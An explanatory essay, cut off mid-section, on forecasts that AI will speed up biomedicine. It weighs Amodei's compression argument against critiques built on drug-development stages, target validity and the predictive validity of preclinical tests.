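# Timelines for transformative AI and biotechnology, and the evidence that the two are converging

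## What is being forecast, and what convergence can mean

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Transformative biotechnology is biotechnology that would change human health, lifespan or security on a comparable scale. Many people expect both soon, and expect them to arrive together.

The expectation rests on two developments. Computing has grown exponentially for decades, and biologists have learned to read and write DNA. They can sequence it (determine the order of its chemical letters), order synthetic DNA from a supplier and, since the gene-editing method CRISPR appeared in 2012, cut it at a chosen place. CFG's *Introducing the Emerging biotechnology atlas*, a guide for European policymakers, describes how each ability grew out of the one before. AI systems learn from data, and biology now produces a great deal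 of it, so the two fields seem well suited to each other. Their combination is usually called "convergence", but the word covers at least three different claims, and people who forecast dates for it often have different events in mind.

### What the dates refer to

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the term transformative AI when it was deciding what to fund. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) first defined the term roughly, by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and then gave a longer definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that kind. They might be able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs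 in 2016, or for more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might itself become the main driver of such a transition.

These tests can be met decades apart. Suppose AI systems could run, from start to finish, a research programme that ended most infectious disease, while care homes, kitchens and building sites still needed people. Transformative AI would then have arrived by the scientist test but not by the jobs test. Two forecasters using different tests could therefore publish dates thirty years apart even if they agreed about every event in between.

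LessWrong's *Transformative AI* entry distinguishes transformative AI, which refers to effects on the world, from artificial general intelligence, which refers to abilities. Forecasting when those effects will occur therefore requires a guess about how quickly people will put the systems to use. Karnofsky's jobs test leaves out that guess because it is based only on what the systems could do. *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed four definitions then in use, all somewhat ambiguous.

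Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ on how much of that work it must be able to do. Karnofsky quoted a Wikipedia definition that required success at "any intellectual task that a human being can" perform, alongside a related term, high-level machine intelligence, which required only that a system do most human professions as well as a typical human. A machine that could replace the average worker in most professions, including accounting, translation and radiology, but could not write a good novel would meet the second definition but not the first. A survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014 asked AI researchers when they expected high-level machine intelligence, so a reader who takes the answers as dates for AGI in the stricter sense will expect it too early.

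Transformative biotechnology has no definition of comparable standing. The closest Karnofsky's essay comes is to list a dramatically better ability to understand and modify the human body or brain among other developments that might rival AI. Without an agreed definition, the forecast date depends on the milestone chosen. Gene editing became a medicine in 2023, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first CRISPR therapy, a sickle cell treatment called Casgevy. But CFG put the price at $2.2 million per patient, and a therapy that few people can get has not changed the health of a population.

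### Three senses of convergence

In its weakest sense, convergence means **parallel advance**: both fields progress quickly at the same time. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report to the US government, refers to the "rapid parallel expansion of capabilities in AI and biotechnology" and, in the same sentence, to the convergence of the two. Rapid progress in both fields establishes convergence only in this weak sense. For example, *Computing in the Life Sciences* (Donkor, Walsh and Titus, 2024) places the spread of microcomputers such as the Apple II in the same decade as the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, but the shared timing doesn't show whether either invention hastened the other.

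**Adoption** is a stronger claim, that biologists use AI widely in their research. Counts of users, papers, tools and projects would be evidence for it. Wide use could have almost any effect on results, including none. Donkor and colleagues recount that biologists ran population genetics calculations on computers in the early 1950s. Biologists relied more heavily on computing in every decade that followed, while the number of new drugs per research dollar fell (a pattern known as Eroom's law).

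The strongest sense of convergence is **dependence**, the claim that faster progress in AI causes faster progress in biomedicine. Karnofsky made a cautious version of this claim, writing that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress in biology and other fields. Most of the excitement about convergence depends on this claim, which is by far the hardest of the three to show.

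Dependence requires a causal link. If companies with AI tools bring drugs to human trials sooner than companies without them, the reason may be that they have more money, choose easier diseases, or work on proteins that others have already studied closely. A fair comparison would control for these differences, for instance by randomly assigning the tool to some projects and not others. Dependence also requires a change in an outcome that people care about. A laboratory that designs ten times as many molecules will produce more medicines only if design was what held it back. And because dependence is a claim about pace, a single gain is not enough. If one AI tool saved every drug project a year, but projects got no faster as AI improved further, biomedicine would have benefited from AI, but its pace would not depend on AI's pace.

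### Two kinds of AI

This debate is difficult partly because "AI" refers to two kinds of system. One kind, the biological model, learns from biological data such as protein structures, DNA sequences or measurements of cells. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of smaller units, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. The shape matters to drug designers because it determines what can attach to the protein. Other biological models are generative, meaning they produce new molecules or sequences instead of predicting properties of existing ones.

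A language model learns mainly from text, by predicting which words come next. On its own, it answers questions. Developers can also connect it to software and laboratory equipment and let it choose each action based on the last result. It then works as a research agent that can search the literature, propose a hypothesis, plan an experiment and analyse the data. CFG sorts these two kinds of system under the headings "predict" and "assist".

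The term "protein LLM" can mislead. These systems have the architecture of a language model but are trained on protein sequences. Donkor and colleagues discuss them together with chatbots, but judged by their training data they are biological models. Language models and biological models can also work together, as when an agent uses a biological model as one of its tools. Still, evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the other. For example, a language model may become much better at writing software while the best predictor of protein shapes does not improve because there are no new measurements to train it on. The National Academies committee mostly excluded general-purpose chatbots from its study, so its findings are mainly about biological models.

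### How a medicine is made

Anyone claiming that progress in biotechnology depends on AI has to specify which part of making a medicine AI would speed up. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* (Vost, Ziv and Deane, 2025), a review of AI methods for drug design, describes the early steps, and regulation governs the later ones. The table combines this review with the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical trials, and the European Medicines Agency's counterpart, *From lab to patient timeline*.

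| Step | Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Would acting on this molecule in the body change the disease? | Genetic and biochemical evidence |
| Molecule | What binds to the target, and could it work as a drug? | Chemical synthesis and laboratory measurement |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Is it reasonably safe to try in people? | Cells and animals |
| Phase I | How much can people tolerate, and how does the body handle it? | 20 to 100 people, over several months |
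| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients, and with what side effects? | Up to several hundred patients, over several months to two years |
| Phase III | Does it benefit a specific group of patients, and does it cause rarer harms? | 300 to 3,000 patients, over one to four years |
| Approval | Do the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients? | The regulator's review of all the data |

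The development of the drug rentosertib (earlier INS018_055) shows what happens inside these steps. Insilico Medicine, which also sells AI software for drug discovery, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. The disease mostly affects people over 60, and without treatment half of them die within two to three years. Ren, Aliper and colleagues, most of whom worked for Insilico, give this account in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024).

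The company began with the **target**. Its program PandaOmics combined measurements of tissue from patients with text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications, and ranked genes by how promising they looked. Staff had limited the candidates to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) that were fairly new to the field and that a small molecule could act on. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Nobody had studied it as a target in this disease, although earlier work had tied it to several processes that drive scarring. AI can fairly be credited with finding the target, although people had narrowed the search.

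To test its method of ranking targets, Insilico trained its models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. The test is sensible, but it measures how well the models predict the industry's interests. Drug companies are often wrong about targets, so a program could predict their choices well without identifying which targets will help patients.

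To design the **molecule**, a generative program called Chemistry42 worked from X-ray structures of TNIK that other scientists had already obtained. Vost and colleagues compare this to cutting a key from the blueprint of the lock, whereas older methods had only a collection of keys that happened to fit. The program proposed compounds that would sit in the pocket where TNIK takes up its chemical fuel and also reach into a deeper cavity behind it, which makes a compound less likely to bind to other kinases. Chemists made some of these compounds. The early ones bound tightly to TNIK but were poor drugs because they dissolved badly, broke down quickly in liver preparations, and interfered with liver enzymes that process other medicines. Further rounds of design and testing led to rentosertib. This cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing compounds is standard in drug discovery, but here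 AI did much of the designing.

When Ren and colleagues tested the compound against a wide panel of kinases, it inhibited TNIK most strongly, but at higher concentrations it also acted on several others involved in scarring. If the drug helps patients, TNIK may therefore not be the whole reason, and a successful trial would be clearer evidence for the molecule than for the AI's choice of target.

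**Laboratory and animal tests** come next, in this case in mice and rats with scarred organs. Their value depends on their predictive validity, which is how closely their ranking of candidates matches how well those candidates would work in patients. A biological model could help by predicting toxicity, if someone has collected the data to train it. To begin human trials in the United States, the developer sends the animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to let the trial proceed or put it on hold.

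**Phases I to III** ask questions that only people's bodies can answer. Phase I usually enrols healthy volunteers and so says little about the disease. Phase II is the first real test of the target: if blocking TNIK does nothing for scarred human lungs, this is where the company will probably find out, years after it made the choice. The FDA warns that Phase II trials are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial, which is why the larger and longer Phase III exists. A drug must pass every stage, so its chance of approval on entering Phase I is a product:

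*likelihood of approval = P(Phase I) × P(Phase II) × P(Phase III) × P(regulatory review)*

Each term is the chance that a drug that has reached that stage will pass it. For drugs in general, the product is less than one in ten, according to a 2019 analysis cited by Vost and colleagues. AI could raise that probability by choosing better targets or molecules, or it could shorten the work between stages without changing the odds. For example, a language-model agent might draft the trial plan, search old records for eligible patients, or prepare the documents for the regulator. But biotechnology, as CFG puts it, "operates at the pace of life", and neither use of AI can shorten the months doctors spend watching whether a patient's breathing holds steady.

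At **approval**, the regulator weighs a medicine's benefits against its risks and checks its labelling and manufacturing, as the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* sets out. The FDA makes the decision itself. In the European Union, an EMA committee votes on a recommendation, the European Commission makes the binding decision, and national and regional authorities then settle what they will pay. An approved medicine can still be unaffordable, as the price of Casgevy suggests, so even approval, the last row of the table, falls some way short of a transformation in health.

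People interpret these steps differently and reach three positions on the forecast. Some hold that AI will do so much of the scientific work that decades of biomedical progress will happen in a few years. Others hold that gaps in biological knowledge, and the time it takes to test medicines in people, will limit the pace of progress however capable AI becomes. A third group expects AI and biology to converge first in biological risk, because tools that help a scientist design a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen.

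## The case that AI will compress decades of biomedical progress into years

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed argument that AI will do decades of biomedical science in a few years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei, who had worked in both biology and neuroscience, predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He called his predictions guesses and warned that they could easily be wrong, but he gave reasons that readers can check one at a time.

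### Amodei's argument

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which it did not when he wrote. He prefers this term to AGI and uses it for a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology. The system could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for days or weeks, and direct laboratory robots or human staff. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026 or might take much longer.

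He grants that intelligence cannot do everything. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he expects science to run short of other things once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five of them:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- data, which may not exist however clever the analyst is
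- complexity, since nobody can predict some systems far ahead
- human constraints, such as the law on clinical trials
- the laws of physics

He considers the first three the main obstacles in biology, with human constraints coming in later, at the trials. He also expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

Amodei's forecast is more about AI research agents than biological models. He envisions a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has them run, and invents new ways of measuring. Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data, and he replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He treats AlphaFold only as a proof of principle in a narrow domain.

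Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field. His examples include CRISPR, better microscopes, DNA sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. He then argues, in what he calls his crucial claim, that with many more talented researchers, the field could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

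He offers several reasons. A tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists could often have made them years earlier. Successful projects often started small, as afterthoughts, so money was not the main factor. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so a large workforce could pursue them at the same time. He limits the speedup to roughly tenfold because some experiments must still follow others, and he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. He thinks a drug that works very well could get through human trials in about a year.

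From this Amodei derives a list of results: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's and most genetic disease, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to draw up the list, and his premises don't support all of it. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and concludes that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, cancer death rates would fall by about 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Some of the recent fall also came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research would not repeat. Amodei concedes in a footnote that researchers might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet being able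 to tell.

### From ten times the tools to ten times the progress

Even if AI made tool discoveries ten times as frequent, biology as a whole would not automatically move ten times as fast. Suppose these discoveries account for a share *s* of progress and everything else continues at its old pace. If the two kinds of progress simply add up, the overall speed-up is

*10s + (1 − s)*

With *s* at one half, the speed-up is 5.5, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take about 9 to 18 years. The result is worse if the other work has to come after the tools, as testing a treatment comes after inventing it. If *s* now stands for the tools' share of the time, the speed-up is

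*1 / (s/10 + (1 − s))*

With *s* again at one half, this comes to about 1.8, and the same progress would take roughly 27 to 55 years. Amodei said "more than half", and a larger share brings both results closer to ten. But his main answer is that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the tools, and for his conclusion to hold, the rest would have to follow about ten times as fast as it does now.

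The record on that is mixed. Eleven years passed between the CRISPR method and the first approved CRISPR medicine, longer than Amodei's whole window. But OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), a policy paper from the company behind ChatGPT, cites a team that developed a personalised CRISPR therapy for one infant in six months, so a mature tool can yield new treatments quickly. DNA sequencing, one of the best tools on Amodei's list, is harder to reconcile with his argument. By OpenAI's figures, sequencing improved a billion-fold, becoming almost free, while the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about 80-fold.

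### Whether past discoveries were waiting for intelligence

The weakest step is the earlier claim that cleverer scientists would have found these tools much sooner. Amodei's main example is CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known of it since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

The history is less favourable to him. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*, but did not know their purpose. In 2005 several groups matched the stretches between such repeats to viral DNA, which was possible because databases of sequenced DNA had grown large enough. In 2007 experiments by scientists at Danisco, a food ingredients company, showed that the system protects bacteria against viruses. Gene editing with the system followed five years later. Much of the 25 years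 therefore went on collecting sequences and doing experiments, and a genius in 1990 would have had few viral genomes to compare. Intelligence would still have helped in places. Several journals rejected one of the 2005 papers before it was published, and better-informed reviewers might have saved that time.

The mRNA vaccines fit the argument even less well. Amodei cites them as a discovery delayed for years by lack of support from other scientists. But someone already had the idea, and lacked only money and other people's confidence. A million more ideas would have to compete for the same funding unless AI also made funders better at choosing among them. Sequencing also required large sums, not just ingenuity. The Human Genome Project, which read the first essentially complete human genome, cost about $3 billion.

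Amodei's other evidence has rival explanations. Scientists who make several great discoveries may be unusually able, but after the first one they also get the best equipment and students. Small projects that succeeded when nobody expected them to may show ingenuity, or they may have been lucky while thousands of others failed. Separating skill from luck and resources would require following a large set of projects from the start, including the failures, but Amodei argues only from successes.

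In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply published by Asimov Press in November 2024, McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational". Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene without trying it. Instruments also limit what data there is to reason about. Biologists discovered RNA molecules with sugars attached only a few years ago, because the usual methods of studying RNA filtered them out. An AI system trained on data from those methods would have found no trace of them.

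Amodei could answer that powerful AI would invent better laboratory methods, and some of McCarty's own examples suggest there is room for them. One salt-marsh bacterium doubles in under ten minutes, about half the time *E. coli* needs, so switching organisms could shorten some routine work. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, hopes to map the connections in a mouse brain for under $100 million, which the Wellcome Trust estimated would cost $10 billion. McCarty agrees that AI would probably speed up such work but doubts that it is necessary. They differ mostly over what has to come first. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce the better experiments, whereas McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before they can build an AI system that accurately models cells.

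McCarty doesn't examine how past tools came about either, so his reply does not refute the tenfold estimate. But Amodei's examples support only a weaker claim, that intelligence was one of several things in short supply. Neither has measured how much faster discovery would go if intelligence were no longer scarce.

### Other forecasters and their reasons

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, makes a similar prediction with less argument. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* includes a clip of him saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". In an April 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said the end of disease was within reach, perhaps in the next decade or so, because AI might cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even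 weeks. Faster design would shorten only the early steps of drug development. The median new drug spends 8.3 years in clinical development, according to OpenAI, so at today's pace most of the medicines that could end disease by 2035 would already have to be in trials.

The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that information technology grows exponentially more powerful because engineers use each generation to build the next. In his view, medicine became an information technology once scientists could read and write genes as data, so it would improve at a similar rate. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects the most diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, after which medicine would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. He also expects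 computer simulations to take over much of the work of human trials.

Kurzweil's argument fails if some part of medicine does not follow the curve, and DNA synthesis is already an example. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but McCarty reports that it has stopped falling since 2020 and may have risen. It stalled even though DNA is as close to pure information as anything in biology, and much closer than a patient's response to a drug.

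OpenAI's paper attributes the slowdown in biomedical discovery to specialisation. As knowledge grows, scientists train for longer and in narrower fields, until experts in neighbouring subjects can hardly understand one another's work. AI could translate between them, so that a geneticist could predict the effect of a mutation without becoming a biophysicist. This mechanism is more modest than Amodei's, because it makes existing scientists more effective rather than adding millions of new ones. The paper gives no date for any cure. It also warns that the gains "will stall" if the United States lacks the laboratories, factories and trial sites to test what AI proposes.

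| Forecaster | Prediction | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | AI can do and direct nearly all of a biologist's work |
| Hassabis | An end to disease | Perhaps about 2035 | AI makes drug design far faster |
| Kurzweil | Life expectancy rises faster than people age | Around 2030, for the most diligent | Medicine improves exponentially, as computing has |
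| OpenAI | Faster discovery | No date | Enough physical capacity to test results |

All four have related commercial interests. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, in what The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* describes as a record share sale. According to a Reuters report that CNA carried that month, the company sells research software, has opened its own laboratory, develops drugs with Bristol Myers Squibb, and has the chief executive of Novartis on its board. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company. Kurzweil has worked for Google and co-founded a business selling longevity supplements. OpenAI sells AI to researchers and, in its paper, asks the government to support more computing infrastructure.

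### What Amodei has said since

In January 2025, Amodei guessed that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO hilariously claims AI will double human lifespans within a decade*. In August 2026, he said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered on their promises, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. In September he published an essay calling for slower AI development, in which he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits but building it too fast would be reckless. If medicine does depend on AI, slowing AI down will delay some cures, and Amodei evidently considers that delay acceptable.

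Two months later, his company was seeking investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported that he had promised to end cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade. Amodei had written in 2024 that he rarely dwelt on AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound like propagandists.

He was more careful on the day the shares began trading. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* quotes him as saying that "sufficiently powerful AI", working with people, "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". He added that results were still early and that trials take time. The forecast has no calendar date, because the decade starts whenever AI becomes powerful enough.

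Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives* reported that he also spoke of his father, who died of a disease that became curable two years later. AI could save many patients like him by bringing cures forward two years, even if it fell far short of a tenfold speed-up.

Aliza Apple, who runs a programme at the drug company Eli Lilly that shares its AI models with smaller firms, told Reuters that claims about curing all disease overstate what the technology can do. "It would be great for them to cure one," she said. Lilly works with AI companies and competes with them, so she too has an interest in the matter.

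### Earlier forecasts of the same kind

People have predicted for at least 45 years that computers would transform drug discovery. In August 1981, when companies were screening about 8,000 compounds for each one that reached the market, a *Discover* magazine article quoted by the science blog Nintil said computers would help chemists avoid blind alleys. Drug companies did adopt the software, and at least one firm that specialises in it has helped to produce approved drugs. But Nintil judges that good thinking and exhaustive experiments still account for most approvals.

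The Human Genome Project brought bigger promises. When scientists announced a draft of the genome in June 2000, President Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the American effort, expected medical treatment to be completely transformed in perhaps 15 or 20 years. The sequence helped scientists identify thousands of mutations that cause disease, and gene-based treatments now exist for some cancers and inherited disorders. But by 2020 most patients with common illnesses were not receiving treatments that came from the genome.

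Two years after Clinton's speech, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It forecast that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science would merge, and that within 10 to 20 years this could bring benefits including direct links between brains and machines, and bodies that were easier to repair and more resistant to ageing. Twenty years later, a small number of people had brain implants, mostly in trials, and no treatment had been shown to slow human ageing. American life expectancy was about 77 years in both 2002 and 2022, although the pandemic and drug overdoses lowered the later figure.

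Kurzweil has the longest list of dated predictions. By his own grading in 2010, 86% of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 for the year 2009 were correct. One that plainly failed was that people would produce most text by dictating to computers. Most of the 147 were about computing, so even a high score would be weak evidence for the accuracy of his medical forecasts.

These forecasters tended to be right that a technology would spread and wrong about how soon patients would benefit. Amodei acknowledges part of this history, writing that the mathematicians and physicists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did not transform it as people had hoped. He answers that they gave human scientists better tools, whereas powerful AI would do the scientists' work itself. None of the earlier forecasts tested that idea, but the forecasters assumed, as he does, that medicines would soon follow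 the discoveries.

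## The case that biological knowledge and human trials set the pace

Many people who develop drugs doubt that medicines follow discoveries so readily. They accept that AI can design molecules faster, and some run AI companies themselves, but they think design seldom limits progress in medicine. In their view, most drugs fail because scientists were wrong about what drives the disease, and the only dependable way to discover such errors is to treat patients and wait for the results.

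### The wrong lock

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug developer Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys. But most drugs that fail in trials already fit their locks, according to *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a November 2026 Wall Street Journal column that the Hindustan Times reprinted. These drugs act on the protein as their designers intended, but patients stay ill because the protein was the wrong target.

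If most drugs fail because they act on the wrong target, better molecules will not cure much more disease. Suppose one target in five is right, and seven molecules in ten are good enough to work when the target is right, so that 14% of drugs succeed. Perfect molecules would raise that figure to 20%, while doubling the share of right targets would raise it to 28% with no better molecules. These numbers are invented, but improving targets helps more whenever bad targets are the more common cause of failure.

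The column gives no count of how often the target is to blame for a failure, and the cause can be hard to establish. The dose may have been too low, the drug may not have reached the diseased tissue, or doctors may have treated patients too late. A company can blame the target only if it knows the drug blocked that target in patients. Some drugs also fail because they are toxic, which better chemistry can sometimes prevent.

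Scientists can be unsure which target a drug acts on even when the drug works. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, give the example of ketamine, an anaesthetic that researchers later found to relieve depression at lower doses. Most thought it worked by blocking the NMDA receptor, a protein on nerve cells, but two other drugs that block this receptor failed in trials. One study suggested that ketamine also acts through the body's opioid system, and another found the opposite. An AI system trained on a database that lists ketamine only as an NMDA blocker might learn something false.

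Companies meanwhile concentrate on the targets they already know. Bruce Booth of Atlas Venture, who has long invested in computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 drug programmes against each of the world's eight most popular targets, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse. A late entrant can still be valuable. Atorvastatin was the fifth statin to reach the American market and became the best-selling one. But a hundredth programme adds little even when the target is right, and all hundred will fail if it is wrong for the disease.

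Patents encourage this behaviour. A company can protect a new molecule, but once an early trial shows that a new target works, competitors can develop drugs for it too, without having paid for the research that found it. The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* links this to the roughly 1,500 cancer compounds that were in human trials in 2018, based on laboratory and animal tests that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. Cheaper molecules would make it more attractive to start trials on such weak evidence.

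AI can also propose new targets, as Insilico's software did with TNIK. But in *AI After Drug Development*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Mahajan says "it is very rare that we don't have enough interesting ideas," and that testing each one is enormously expensive. He works for Noetik, which uses AI to predict which patients will respond to cancer drugs, so he has a stake in trials being the bottleneck.

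### Predictive validity

Because trials cost so much, developers first test candidates on substitutes for patients, such as isolated proteins, cells and mice. How well this works depends on the tests' predictive validity. Jack Scannell, who coined the term "Eroom's law", and Jim Bosley express predictive validity in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) as a correlation coefficient, *ρ*, between a test's results and a more definitive measure, such as regulatory approval, in samples large enough to rule out chance. At 0 the test doesn't help predict how a candidate would do in people, and at 1 it ranks all candidates perfectly.

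A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. It has predictive validity here if its results predict what happens in human patients. A mouse experiment can be perfectly repeatable and still irrelevant to patients. Larger samples improve reliability, but they don't reduce the biological differences between mice and people.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a test score *Y* and a true quality *R*, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The developer takes forward every candidate that scores at least *y*, and a candidate is truly good if its quality is at least *r*. The share of chosen candidates that are truly good is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

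*PPV = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)*

A developer who can test more candidates can be more selective by setting *y* higher. Scannell and Bosley calculated the PPV for searches of many sizes, assuming first that one candidate in 100 was truly good and then that one in 100,000 was. Over much of the range, raising *ρ* by 0.1 improved the PPV more than testing ten times as many candidates. They suspect that most drug researchers would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise.

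A simpler calculation, which is not from their paper, shows where the result comes from. Measure both test score and true quality in standard deviations from the average. A candidate that scores *Y* on the test then has an expected true quality of *ρY*. If the developer picks the top scorer among *N* candidates,

*expected true quality = ρ × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)*

The expected maximum is 3.24 for 1,000 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying by *ρ* gives the expected quality of the chosen candidate:

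| Predictive validity (*ρ*) | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 4.38 |

When the test's predictive validity (*ρ*) is 0.5, searching 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising *ρ* to 0.6 with 1,000 candidates gives 1.94, so a gain of 0.1 in predictive validity improves expected quality about as much as a tenfold larger search. The larger search adds so little because extreme scores are rare, and because the highest-scoring candidates are partly those whose quality the test overestimates most.

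Search size matters more when the test is already good. At a *ρ* of 0.9, testing ten times as many candidates adds 0.55, which is more than a perfect test would add to the smaller search. Scannell and Bosley also found that search size mattered most when tests were accurate and good candidates were very rare. They often, but not always, got similar results with distributions other than the normal one.

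If the tests for a disease are poor, AI could help a great deal by improving them, but it will help little if it only enlarges the search. The table does show a real gain from making the search a thousand times larger, and computing may be cheap enough to do that. But nobody can try a million compounds in mice, so a search that large needs a computer model as its test. If the model has a *ρ* of only 0.3, the best of a million candidates has an expected quality of 1.46, which is lower than that of the best of 1,000 from a laboratory test with a *ρ* of 0.5.

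Something like this may have happened with antibiotics. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals to see whether they affected the infection. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested around 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial targets. The small searches were more productive, as Scannell, Bosley and colleagues recount in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. The comparison somewhat favors the older method, since the later companies had to find drugs that earlier searches had missed. The evidence from hepatitis C is cleaner. Developing drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until scientists found a way to make its genetic material copy itself in laboratory cells. Companies could then use those cells to screen and improve compounds, and the resulting drugs transformed treatment.

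Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a single test with a *ρ* of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three tests in a row, each with a *ρ* of 0.6, found one for every 70. A second test can even make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the truth. AI could run into this problem because a program that learns to predict the results of a misleading mouse test will reproduce the test's errors.

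Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, argue that some early AI drug companies mistakenly chose laboratory tests that suited machine learning but modelled human disease poorly. They call poor tests "false positive-generating devices", which AI only runs faster.

Scannell and Bosley also suggest why drug research might have become less productive even as its tools improved. A good test leads to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics. Companies then lose interest in the disease and the test falls out of use, as happened with laboratory models of stomach acid. Bad tests stay in use because they never produce the drug that would make them unnecessary, so the average quality of the tests in use declines.

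The theory fits the history, but nobody has measured the decline. Developers test in people only the candidates that passed earlier tests, so they never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Scannell and colleagues concede that even distinguishing a *ρ* of 0.5 from 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of candidates. Most of the work on the subject also comes from Scannell and his collaborators, so agreement among their papers is not independent support.

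### Whether AI could supply better tests

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that AI should therefore work on the tests, as Amodei's virtual biologist is meant to do. In an essay on whether AI will cure cancer, a writer for Transformer, a publication about AI, summarises the hope that superintelligent systems would design better experiments, need fewer measurements, simulate measurements nobody has made, and find patterns in forgotten data.

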